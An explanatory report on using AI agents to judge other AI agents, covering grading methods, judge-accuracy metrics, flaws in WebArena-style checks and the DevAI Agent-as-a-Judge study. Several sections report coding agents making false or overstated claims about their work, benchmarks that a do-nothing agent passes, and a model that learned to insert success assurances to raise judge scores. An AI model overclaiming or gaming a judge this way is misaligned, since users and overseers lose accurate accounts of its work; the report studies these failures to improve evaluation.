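# Using AI agents to judge other AI agents: advantages, reliability and evaluation beyond human ability

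## What does it mean for one AI agent to judge another?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code interpreter. Agents write software, handle customer requests and compile research reports, and after each run someone has to decide whether the work is right. Developers have mostly left that decision to test programs and human reviewers, but increasingly they give it to a second agent, which opens the files, runs the code or visits the website before it returns a verdict. This is usually called "agent-as-a-judge". *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) traces it to a 2024 system that graded coding agents on DevAI, a set of 55 AI development tasks.

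A case from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, illustrates the difficulty a judge faces. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing because its database lacked certain tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-read its own routine only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, but its claim about what the edit achieved was false.

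Agents' reports on their own work are often unreliable. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from SWE-chat with the records of what the agents had done, and 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and for every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy. *AgentSWE* (2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them) in which coding agents build other agents. All nine of the builders' unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

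A judge therefore needs better evidence than the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things a judge could examine. The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, thought and did at each step. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end its trajectory with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

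### Four ways to grade a run

A rule-based check is a program, written in advance, that decides whether an agent succeeded by comparing its answer with an expected one or inspecting the final state of the system. For the missing tables, a short script could start the server and list what the database contains. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they cover only what their author thought of, and they can pass failures as well as fail successes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the faulty tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. OpenAI describes a related fault in coding benchmarks, where tests from open-source projects may reject valid solutions because a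 developer wrote them to validate one particular change.

Checks can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects in which a patch passes if it satisfies the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among them. Some of the rejected patches were only badly written, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not treat this result as a limit on the agents' ability, because they had only one attempt and no feedback.

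Human judges can inspect anything they choose and notice faults that nobody anticipated. They are also slow, expensive and less consistent than their role as the standard suggests. METR gave the same maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without saying where any patch came from, and the maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR therefore reports its results as a share of that baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

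An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict from a fixed set of material, without gathering anything further. The material usually includes the task and the trajectory, and sometimes a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference answer (a correct solution prepared in advance). An LLM judge can grade free-form work for which no one could write a test, and can do so faster than a person can. In the database repair, it might spot the discarded commands by reading the code, but it could not find out what happened when the server restarted.

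Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how much this matters, using customer-service runs for which the final database state was known. He asked five models, under five prompts, to distinguish runs that had succeeded from failed runs in which the agent claimed success. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, even with the full task specification. AUROC here is the chance that the judge finds a random false success more doubtful than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. The judges relied on confident closing language, and rated runs that contained it 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the run had succeeded. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones, but any model would lack the same information.

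A judge agent runs its own checks and bases its verdict on them. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents up to five hours to build a web application from a written description. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then starts the application and uses it through a browser, creating accounts, filling in forms and clicking buttons. It follows 6 to 23 prepared workflows for each application and marks each step as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

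This judge can catch a button that does nothing, even when the builder confidently reports that it works. It cannot detect faults that never show in the browser, such as poor code, and it can misinterpret what it finds. Tran and colleagues also compared different evaluators on the same steps, and agreement between pairs ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%. *CAP* (2026), which presents a benchmark for browser agents, describes a trade-off between hand-written checks, which are precise but take work in proportion to the number of tasks, and judge agents, which need more computation. Only direct comparisons can show whether the extra checking yields better verdicts than reading alone.

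### The formal difference

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the contrast between the two AI judges into symbols. Their LLM judge is a single function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing being judged, C is the context supplied with it, J is the judging model and ŷ is the verdict. J bases its verdict only on the evidence in x and C.

Their judge agent works in a loop:

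a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| s_t | The judge's state before check t: the starting material plus all findings so far | The task, the agent's trajectory and any notes |
| π | The policy, which selects the next check given the state | "The report claims the tables exist, so test that" |
| a_t | The check selected | Restart the server and query the database |
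| Ω | Whatever carries out the check and returns a result | The running server |
| o_t | The result | A missing-table error |
| u | The rule that adds the result to the state | Record that the claim failed |
| T | The point at which checking ends | After this error, or after further checks |
| g | The rule that turns the final state into a verdict | A failed central claim means "not fixed" |

The sign ~ means "drawn from", so a policy may select different checks from the same state on different occasions. The starting state, s_0, holds x and the initial context. If the loop stopped there, the judge would have only what an LLM judge has, so the whole advantage has to come from the results o_t. Those results are also a new source of error. You et al. point out that a judge may test the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misinterpret what a tool returns. Each mistake then enters the state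 and can shape later checks, and the final verdict may still look well supported.

You et al. count a system as a judge agent even if it always runs the same tests and then uses the results, which is close to how the browser judge in *Vibe Code Bench* works. They exclude a panel of models that each give an overall score and then vote, since no member checks anything in particular. They include judges that revise their opinions after reading one another's critiques, even if none of them uses a tool. This report uses "judge agent" more narrowly, only for systems that gather evidence themselves, because a debate among models that have all read the same trajectory cannot establish whether the tables exist.

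### How to score a judge

Suppose 10 of 100 runs succeed. A judge that always answers "failed" is right about the other 90. Its agreement rate, the share of cases in which a judge's verdict matches the truth or another judge's verdict, is 90% when measured against the truth, even though its verdicts don't depend on what happened in the runs.

Other measures expose it. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised, here 0 out of 10. Precision is the share of runs judged successful that really were, and it has no value here because the judge called nothing a success. Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for luck:

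κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge gave its verdicts in the same proportions without looking at the runs. The judge labels every run "failed" and 90% of runs do fail, so p_e is 0.9. p_o is also 0.9, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

A second judge recognises 8 of the 10 successes but also passes 6 of the failed runs, which are false positives. It agrees with the truth on 92 runs, only two more than a judge that marks every run as failed without looking. Yet its recall is 80%, its precision is 57% (8 of 14) and its kappa is about 0.62. When either successes or failures are rare, the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how well a judge tells them apart.

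A single average can also hide where a judge goes wrong. *EvoWeb* (2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents modify web applications and a browser agent tests the results. Human annotators reviewed 300 of the browser agent's tests without seeing its verdicts. In the 261 cases they could assess from its screenshots, they agreed exactly with the agent 95.0% of the time. In the 39 cases where they had to inspect the live application, they agreed 38.5% of the time. The combined rate is about 88%.

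### What the verdict is for

How much error is acceptable in a judge depends on how its judgments are used. Developers comparing systems mainly need the right ranking, and a judge can be quite inaccurate and still provide it if its error rates are similar for each system. Suppose agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 40%, and the judge wrongly fails a tenth of successes and wrongly passes a fifth of failures for both. The measured scores are 55% and 48%, which are wrong but in the right order. If the judge instead passes two fifths of B's failures, perhaps because B writes more persuasive reports, B's score rises to 60% and it ranks above A. METR's maintainers found a similar problem with tests, because GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models and test suites don't measure code quality.

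A judge's errors do more harm when its verdicts are used as rewards in training, because the developer adjusts the agent to earn more favourable verdicts. Random errors may partly average out over many runs, but if the judge consistently approves a certain kind of bad output, the agent can learn to produce it. You and colleagues warn that such training may reinforce a judge's systematic errors. Yang and colleagues cite an example from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model had to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate.

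A decision about whether to deploy an agent depends more on how well it performs than on how it ranks against others. METR found that pass rates from automated tests were about 24 percentage points higher than maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates. A team choosing between two models could perhaps accept that gap if it were similar for both, but a team deciding whether an agent may merge its own patches without review could not. A judge's two kinds of error also have very different consequences in deployment. If it wrongly flags a completed refund, an employee spends a few minutes checking it, but if it wrongly passes a refund that never happened, the customer believes the matter is closed and, as Advani notes, nobody looks again until the damage has built up.

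All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which runs succeeded. For the missing tables, a restart was enough to find out. For the patches in METR's study, the best available evidence was the opinion of maintainers who rejected about a third of the work their own projects had accepted. This leaves two questions about judge agents. The first is how reliable they are on work that human experts can still check. The second is how anyone could tell whether their verdicts are correct once agents outperform those experts, since agreement with a person would no longer show it.

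## How were agents graded before, and what part did people play?

Researchers usually test a new judge by comparing its verdicts with those of an older method, so its measured reliability depends on how good the older method was. Many early benchmarks for web and phone agents compared an agent's actions with a recording of a person doing the same task. In Android in the Wild, a collection of human demonstrations on Android phones, the agent is given the opening steps of a demonstration and scores if it predicts the next one. This method penalizes an agent for taking a different route that would have reached the goal, and rewards it for copying a person's mistakes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, reviewed demonstrations for 120 of these tasks and found that about 36% had failed, often because the person stopped early, did the wrong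 task or got a detail wrong. The step-by-step score also ranked the larger version of an agent called Auto-UI above the smaller one, although the larger version completed almost no tasks.

Some benchmark designers therefore began to check only what an agent had achieved, not how it got there. Either programs or people can do this checking.

### WebArena's programs

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software development site and a shop's management system, and adds tools such as a map. Testers run the sites on their own machines and can reset them to a fixed starting state, so every agent sees the same orders, posts and products. Programs score all 812 tasks without a human judge, though they use GPT-4 for some answers.

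When a question has one standard answer, the program accepts only an exact match. For example, one task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations in the shop's history. The reference answer is "Samantha Jones", so "The customer is Samantha Jones" would fail.

The program checks for required facts when an answer's wording can vary. In another task, the agent gets a phone number and must give the customer's name and email address. Its answer passes if it contains "Sean Miller" and the correct email address, whatever else it contains.

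GPT-4 grades answers that vary too much for either rule. One task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times from AMC Waterfront to Randyland. The reference answer is 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. A program that only searched for the two durations would pass an answer that swapped them and fail one that wrote "2:58". GPT-4 instead receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and is told to grade the agent's answer as a teacher would grade a student's. It returns "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and only "correct" earns the point. GPT-4 is therefore an LLM judge with a reference answer, and it receives no record of the run.

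Zhou and colleagues needed GPT-4 to grade 82 tasks. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a duration, so they tested GPT-4 on 900 generated examples of each kind, and it made no errors. They also reviewed 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

For tasks that change something on a site, the program inspects the site itself. One task is to post a question on the forum about whether the user needs a car in New York. After the run, the program finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the text. The address must contain "/f/nyc", which shows that the agent chose the New York section, and the text must contain "a car in NYC". The agent may take any steps that produce this result. For other tasks, the program gets the information it needs from the site's database or programming interface. For a navigation task, such as showing the user the merge requests (proposed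 code changes) assigned to them, the program only compares the address of the final page with the expected one.

### What people contributed

People did most of their work on WebArena before any agent started. The research team wrote 241 templates with blanks, then filled in the blanks in different ways to produce the 812 tasks. Team members and an outside annotator prepared the reference answers. Two annotators answered each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. Three team members who knew JavaScript wrote the programs that inspect the sites, which required them to carry out each task themselves. Each new task requires all this work, but the work doesn't have to be repeated for each agent tested.

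People also set the human baseline, which is their score on the same tasks under stated conditions. Zhou and colleagues gave five computer science graduate students one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%), taking 110 seconds per task on average. They did somewhat worse on questions (74.68%) than on the other tasks (81.32%). The best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41%, but it was tested on all 812 tasks rather than these 170.

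In 2023 the gap was so wide that the difference in tasks hardly mattered. The baseline is reported to two decimal places, but it comes from only 170 tasks, and chance in the choice of tasks could move it by about six percentage points in either direction. Half of the students' failures were fairly mild, such as giving a distance instead of the requested time, or a name without the email address. More careful workers might therefore do better, and people who don't know what a merge request is would presumably do worse. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people with other backgrounds may score differently.

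The students also knew that some tasks were impossible and that they should answer "N/A" to those. GPT-4 scored 14.41% without that instruction. With it, GPT-4 wrongly labeled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70%.

### WebVoyager's human judges

People judged the runs in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested a web agent on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Flight prices can change from one day to the next, and a request for a summary has many good answers, so only 22.3% of the tasks had a reference answer that the team considered complete and stable for the time being. A WebArena-style program would have had nothing to compare most answers with.

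Human evaluators received every screenshot and action from a run and judged, yes or no, whether the agent had completed the task. An LLM judge reads the same kind of record.

For 300 of the tasks, three annotators judged each run. Before they discussed their judgments, their agreement was 0.7 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. On the whole benchmark, human evaluators passed 59.1% of the agent's runs. If the pass rate was similar on the 300 tasks, a kappa of 0.7 means that any two annotators agreed on about 85% of runs.

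He et al. then gave the same job to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. This LLM judge received only the task, the agent's answer and some or all of the screenshots. They compared its verdicts with a single agreed human label for each run.

| Screenshots given to GPT-4V | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Runs GPT-4V judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
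| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

GPT-4V was a better judge when it saw more of the run. When it saw only the last screenshot, it marked many more runs as failures, probably because the page that proved the answer had appeared earlier. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4V with the full record agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. This comparison slightly favors the model. The annotators' kappa measures agreement between individuals before they conferred, while GPT-4V's measures agreement with labels reached through discussion, which probably contain fewer mistakes.

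### A model judge against WebArena's programs

Pan and colleagues compared LLM judges with WebArena's grading programs. Each judge received the instruction, the agent's actions and reply, and either the final screenshot or a written description of it. GPT-4V agreed with the programs in 80.6% of cases. Agreement was highest, at 82.1%, when a smaller model described the screenshot and GPT-4 gave the verdict.

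These figures are much weaker evidence of good judgement than the 85.3% from WebVoyager, though they look close to it. When Pan and colleagues ran the agent, it completed only 15.6% of the tasks. A judge that always answered "failed" would have matched the programs in about 84% of cases and beaten every judge they tried. On WebVoyager, where more than half of the runs succeeded, no fixed answer would have matched the human labels much more than 60% of the time.

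The judges could still tell successes from failures to some extent. Pan and colleagues had the agent reflect and try again whenever the judge marked a run as failed, for up to three rounds. With GPT-4V as the judge, this raised the agent's success rate by a relative 29%. A judge that marked every run as failed would have made the agent repeat its successful runs too, and they found that repeating a successful run nearly always ended in failure.

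Some of the disagreement may also have come from the benchmark. Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. They attributed about half of the errors by GPT-4V and GPT-4 to faulty reasoning, and about 30% to ambiguous tasks or success criteria.

### Why both methods came under strain

A grading program that requires particular words or a particular page will reject some valid solutions. AgentRewardBench, a later collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, confirmed that rule-based checks miss successes. Programs can also pass runs that should fail, and the most detailed criticism of WebArena's scoring is mainly about this problem.

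*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. The checklist covers whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and whether a passing score shows that the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on the first point, seven had faults on the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

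Zhu and colleagues note that WebArena's exact matching cannot handle a correct answer that is worded differently, but the errors they measured overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. One cause is that the check for required content ignores everything else in the answer, so an agent can list all the candidates on a page and pass if the right one is among them. Another is the grading of impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that the shop doesn't publish. When grading these, GPT-4 accepted an empty reply as equivalent to the expected "N/A", so an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the benchmark, almost a third of the best GPT-4 agent's score in 2023.

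GPT-4 also made a more obvious mistake on a task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and GPT-4 marked it correct. Zhou and colleagues had found no errors in 900 durations, but they had tested whether GPT-4 recognises the same duration in different formats, and here it had to add two numbers first.

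Checking the final state of a site can also miss mistakes. WebArena's programs check only the part of the site that the task concerns, so an agent that published the right post but also deleted somebody else's could still pass. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests break the company's rules, and an agent passes those tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it did nothing at all. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

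Even a correctly written check can break when it relies on a live website that later changes. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and many of its checks look for particular elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46, which lowered the then-leading open-source agent's measured score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. WebArena avoids changes to live sites by hosting its own copies, but these also need upkeep. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents an interface for web agents, reports results on only 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

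Human judges can cope with a redesigned page, but they have a lot to read. The agent in *WebVoyager* could take up to 15 steps, so a person judging one full set of 643 runs may have to look through more than 9,000 screenshots. *WebVoyager* used human labels for its main comparison of three systems, and GPT-4V as the judge when testing other models in its agent. Fifteen steps is short by current standards. The coding agents in *Vibe Code Bench* may work for five hours, and no reviewer could read many records of that length with equal care.

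### Better checks, and the human baseline

WebArena-Verified, an audited release from the software company ServiceNow, tries to repair the programs without bringing back human judges. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which tests its own agents on the release, describes three changes. The auditors reviewed the tasks and reference answers, since Zhu and colleagues had criticised the original for not guarding against ambiguous tasks and wrong answers. They made the scoring deterministic, so that the same run always gets the same verdict. They also put the benchmark's data under version control, so that researchers can confirm that two agents faced the same test. According to *Web$hell*, the new checks examine the agent's final response and its recorded interactions with the site.

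Other researchers have gone back to human review on a smaller scale. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human audit of a 165-task subset of WebArena. The strongest set-up, an agent running on GPT-5.5, completed 63 tasks (38.18%) after the auditors corrected the scores. That is less than half the human baseline, but the agent was limited to 25 steps, and the study does not present the figure as a record. Many of the failed runs ended in scrolling loops, premature answers or unfinished workflows.

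It is unclear whether the best current agents exceed 78.24%, partly because scores reported for WebArena come from different tests. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for web, desktop and phone tasks, used its own version of the scoring, in which five GPT-4.1 judges vote on answers that need interpretation. Voting can cancel out random errors, but not a mistake that all five copies of the model tend to make. The students' baseline comes from 170 tasks in the original release, before the audit. Even a score of 80% under the original checks would not show that an agent had overtaken people, because the difference would be smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline and could be explained by the inflation that Zhu and colleagues measured. For a fair comparison, people and agents would need to attempt the same audited tasks under the same checks.

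## How did the first judge agent work, and how did it compare with human experts?

In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (October 2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues proposed using a second agent, instead of grading programs or human reviewers, to look through the first agent's files and decide which parts of the task it has completed. They objected to benchmarks that record only whether a run succeeded, because that does not show where a failed run went wrong. An expanded version (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, with further tests of the judge and of the human experts.

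Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had described a similar approach a few weeks earlier in *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (Cognition, 2024), and Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. According to *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, an online overview, Cognition's internal benchmark used agents as evaluators and included visual checks of the results. Zhuge and colleagues named the method and published a detailed comparison with human experts.

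### The tasks

DevAI, the benchmark they built for this comparison, consists of 55 small AI development tasks, such as training a classifier or forecasting a shop's sales. One task asks the agent to follow a blog post about hiding words in images. It has three requirements:

| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| R0: `src/visualize.py` contains a script for generating images with hidden text, set up as the blog post instructs | Nothing |
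| R1: the images have 1080p resolution and are in `results/` | R0 |
| R2: control images containing the word "FUTURE" are in `results/` | R1 |

The 55 tasks have 365 requirements in total, or six to seven each, and a judge answers yes or no to every one. Zhuge and colleagues count the answers in two ways. The independent count takes each requirement by itself. The dependent count credits a requirement only if the agent has also met everything that requirement depends on, so an agent that never wrote the script scores zero out of three, even if suitable images are in the right folder. DevAI also lists 125 "preferences", which are less strict than requirements.

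The requirements mostly concern whether the agent built something, not how well the result performs. For example, a task on recognising emotion in speech requires the agent to save the model's accuracy in a particular file but sets no minimum accuracy. Some instructions have no corresponding requirement. The hidden-text task includes an instruction to verify that the words are in the images, but none of R0, R1 and R2 covers that.

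Zhuge and colleagues ran three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, on the tasks. All three used GPT-4o as their language model and had 30 minutes per task. The researchers saved each agent's trajectory and the files it left behind, and the judges worked from these after the runs ended.

### One requirement, step by step

The final version of the judge agent has five modules. To decide whether an agent has met R0, it proceeds roughly as follows:

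1. The graph module maps the agent's workspace: its folders, its files and how they depend on one another.
2. The locate module compares R0 with that map and returns the paths of up to five relevant files. Here the obvious one is `src/visualize.py`.
3. The read module opens the file. It can handle 33 formats, including code, images, videos and documents, so for R2 it could open the control images themselves.
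4. The retrieve module searches the trajectory for the latest steps that involved the file, and extracts any errors or warnings from them.
5. The ask module gives the collected evidence and the text of R0 to the language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short justification that refers to particular code or results.

The judge then repeats the process for R1 and R2. Zhuge and colleagues illustrate the task with an agent that could not open the blog post and wrote a function that returns nothing. A program that only checked whether `src/visualize.py` exists would pass this agent, but a judge that opens the file can see that the function is empty.

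None of the judge's modules runs the agent's code. The judge infers what the code does by reading it, the files it produced and any errors in the trajectory. It counts as a judge agent in this report because it selects and opens files itself, but it investigates less than the browser judge in *Vibe Code Bench*, which clicks through the finished application.

The retrieve module needs a trajectory, so Zhuge and colleagues tested the judge both with and without one. They had to write extra code to record the trajectories, and they describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice. They also had to shorten long trajectories. Cutting the beginning did less harm than cutting the end, which usually describes the final state of the project. Within a single step, cutting the middle worked better, because error messages tend to appear near the start and the location of the error near the end.

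### The three experts

Three of the paper's authors, each with more than five years' experience in AI research and development, served as the human experts. They discussed basic standards, then separately judged every requirement for all three agents, which took them 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours, or 58 hours in total. Zhuge and colleagues kept the instructions short because they wanted to observe the biases that ordinary human graders would bring.

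Pairs of experts disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some experts missed details, such as a brief error message in a long log, but they also applied different standards. According to the notes they wrote afterwards, one ran the code where possible, another thought this unnecessary, and the third ran nothing and judged the code by eye. The third was also lenient about vague requirements. If a requirement listed two kinds of image preprocessing as examples, this expert thought an agent that did just those two had done enough.

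The experts then met for 9.5 hours, or 28.5 working hours between them, and argued from the evidence until they agreed on every requirement. This consensus became the standard for scoring all the judges, and the experts' own first-round verdicts were scored against it too. The discussion overturned the majority verdict from the first round on 5% to 6% of requirements. The expert who had run the code was closest to the consensus for all three agents.

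The agents performed poorly by this standard. GPT-Pilot met 44.80% of the requirements on the independent count, OpenHands 42.89% and MetaGPT 22.13%. On the dependent count, the figures fell to 28.96%, 28.68% and 6.55%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one of the 55 tasks, and MetaGPT completed none.

### Agreement with the consensus

The table below gives each judge's rate of agreement with the consensus on individual requirements, taken from the paper's main results table. The last row is an addition to the paper's results, calculated from the consensus totals, and gives the score of a hypothetical judge that always answers "unsatisfied".

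| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, without trajectories | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Judge agent, without trajectories | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| LLM judge, with trajectories | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Judge agent, with trajectories | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Single expert, average of three | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
| Best single expert | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
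| Majority vote of the experts | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |
| Always "unsatisfied" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The paper's running text gives 92.07% as the judge agent's result on OpenHands with trajectories, but in the table that figure belongs to MetaGPT.

The judge agent did better than the LLM judge in every comparison. The difference is largest on OpenHands without trajectories, where the LLM judge accepted only 11.47% of the requirements and agreed with the experts barely more often than it would have by rejecting everything. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.11 for the LLM judge and 0.80 for the judge agent. The LLM judge's agreement with the experts was much higher on MetaGPT, at 84.15%, but MetaGPT failed most requirements, so rejecting everything would have scored 77.9%.

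Trajectories did not always help the LLM judge. On MetaGPT, its agreement fell by 15 points when it received them, to well below the score for rejecting every requirement. Judging from the totals, it accepted about 69 unmet requirements with trajectories and about 24 without. Zhuge and colleagues do not explain this. The model may have accepted the agent's descriptions of its own work as true, as Advani's judges did when an agent closed with a confident message.

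The comparison with people is closer. The judge agent beat the best single expert only on OpenHands, by about half a percentage point, or two requirements out of 365. On MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot, the best expert was ahead whether or not the judge agent had trajectories. With trajectories, the judge agent beat the average expert on all three agents, but without them it was slightly below average on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. The average is fairly easy to beat because one expert matched the consensus only 76% to 83% of the time. The judge agent with trajectories tied with the middle expert of the three on MetaGPT, lost by about a point on GPT-Pilot and won by about a point on OpenHands.

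### Judge shift

Zhuge and colleagues also report a measure called judge shift, which is the difference between the share of requirements that a judge accepts and the share that the consensus accepts. If FP is the number of requirements that the judge wrongly accepts, FN the number that it wrongly rejects and N the total, then:

shift = |FP − FN| / N

disagreement = (FP + FN) / N

The shift can understate the judge agent's errors because wrong acceptances offset wrong rejections, while the disagreement counts both. On OpenHands without trajectories, the judge agent accepted 42.62% of the requirements and the experts accepted 42.89%, a shift of 0.27 percentage points. But their verdicts differed on 9.56% of the requirements, or about 35. The judge agent wrongly accepted about 17 and wrongly rejected about 18, so overall it accepted only one fewer requirement than the experts.

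Yu confuses shift with disagreement, writing that the judge agent's decisions differed from the human majority 0.3% of the time and the LLM judge's 31% of the time. Those figures are the shifts on OpenHands, and they were measured against the experts' consensus, not their majority vote. The disagreement rates are 9.56% and 39.62%. The judge agent is still far better, but it disagreed with the experts' consensus more than 30 times as often as Yu's figure suggests.

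A judge can have a small shift and still often disagree with the experts. With trajectories, the LLM judge's shift on OpenHands was 0.27 points, the same as the judge agent's without them, but it disagreed with the experts on 29% of the requirements. Its shift was small because its errors, about 54 wrong acceptances and 53 wrong rejections, nearly cancelled out. A developer who used its verdicts to decide which parts of a project to repair would often have chosen the wrong ones.

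For ranking agents, however, the shift matters more than the agreement rate, and here the judge agent had a problem that its agreement rates don't show. On the dependent count, the experts found GPT-Pilot and OpenHands almost equal, at 28.96% and 28.68%. The judge agent without trajectories gave GPT-Pilot 39.89% and OpenHands 26.50%, so a developer would have concluded that GPT-Pilot was much better. In about three quarters of its errors on GPT-Pilot, the judge agent wrongly accepted the work. One expert noted that GPT-Pilot's code often pointed to dummy data, which may have looked adequate to a judge that saw only the files. With trajectories, the judge agent gave the two agents 30.60% and 28.14%, close to the experts' result.

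### Which modules helped

Zhuge and colleagues originally designed eight modules. In an ablation study, they added the modules one at a time and measured agreement with the consensus on OpenHands. When a module made the results much worse, they removed it before trying the next.

| Module added | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% |
| Graph | 75.95% |
| Read | 82.24% |
| Locate | 90.44% |
| Search (then removed) | 86.06% |
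| Retrieve | 90.16% |
| Planning | 88.52% |
| Memory | 87.97% |

Agreement rose by 25 points between the first row and the fourth, as the judge gained a map of the project, the contents of its files and a way to select the relevant ones. The judge used GPT-4o throughout. In the 2025 version, Zhuge and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with other models, and agreement ranged from 87.76% with Llama 3.2 to 92.95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Access to the relevant files therefore mattered much more than the choice among these four models.

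The search module was meant to find relevant snippets of code, but the projects contained only hundreds of lines, so all the code usually fitted into the model's input. Selecting snippets could only lose information. The judge also performed worse with either of two other search methods than with no search. Zhuge and colleagues expect search to become useful in larger projects.

The planning module let the judge decide what to examine next. Of the judge's parts, it most resembles the policy π in the formal description of a judge agent, but it made the judge slightly worse. Its plans were unstable, so the judge sometimes collected inconsistent evidence. Without it, the judge follows much the same sequence for every requirement and mainly chooses which files to open.

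The memory module stored earlier verdicts so that the judge could use them when it reached a requirement that depended on an earlier one. For example, if the judge had already accepted the script in R0, it could use that verdict when judging the images in R1. But an error about R0 could lead to an error about R1, and Zhuge and colleagues suspect that even a correct "satisfied" made the judge too ready to accept later requirements. The final judge therefore considers each requirement without using earlier verdicts.

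The losses from planning and memory were small, about six and two requirements respectively. Both figures come from one agent's runs and one 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about whether a current model would plan its own checks badly.

### Cost

The experts spent 86.5 hours on the three agents' runs, including the discussion, which Zhuge and colleagues estimate would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. The judge agent took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in model fees, about 2.3% of the experts' time and 2.4% of their cost. For comparison, running one coding agent on all 55 tasks cost $210.65 on average.

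In this experiment, the LLM judge finished in 11 minutes, faster than the judge agent, but its verdicts were worse and it cost $29.63, only 95 cents less. According to Zhuge and colleagues, its simpler design saved little money because it had no modules to pick out the relevant material.

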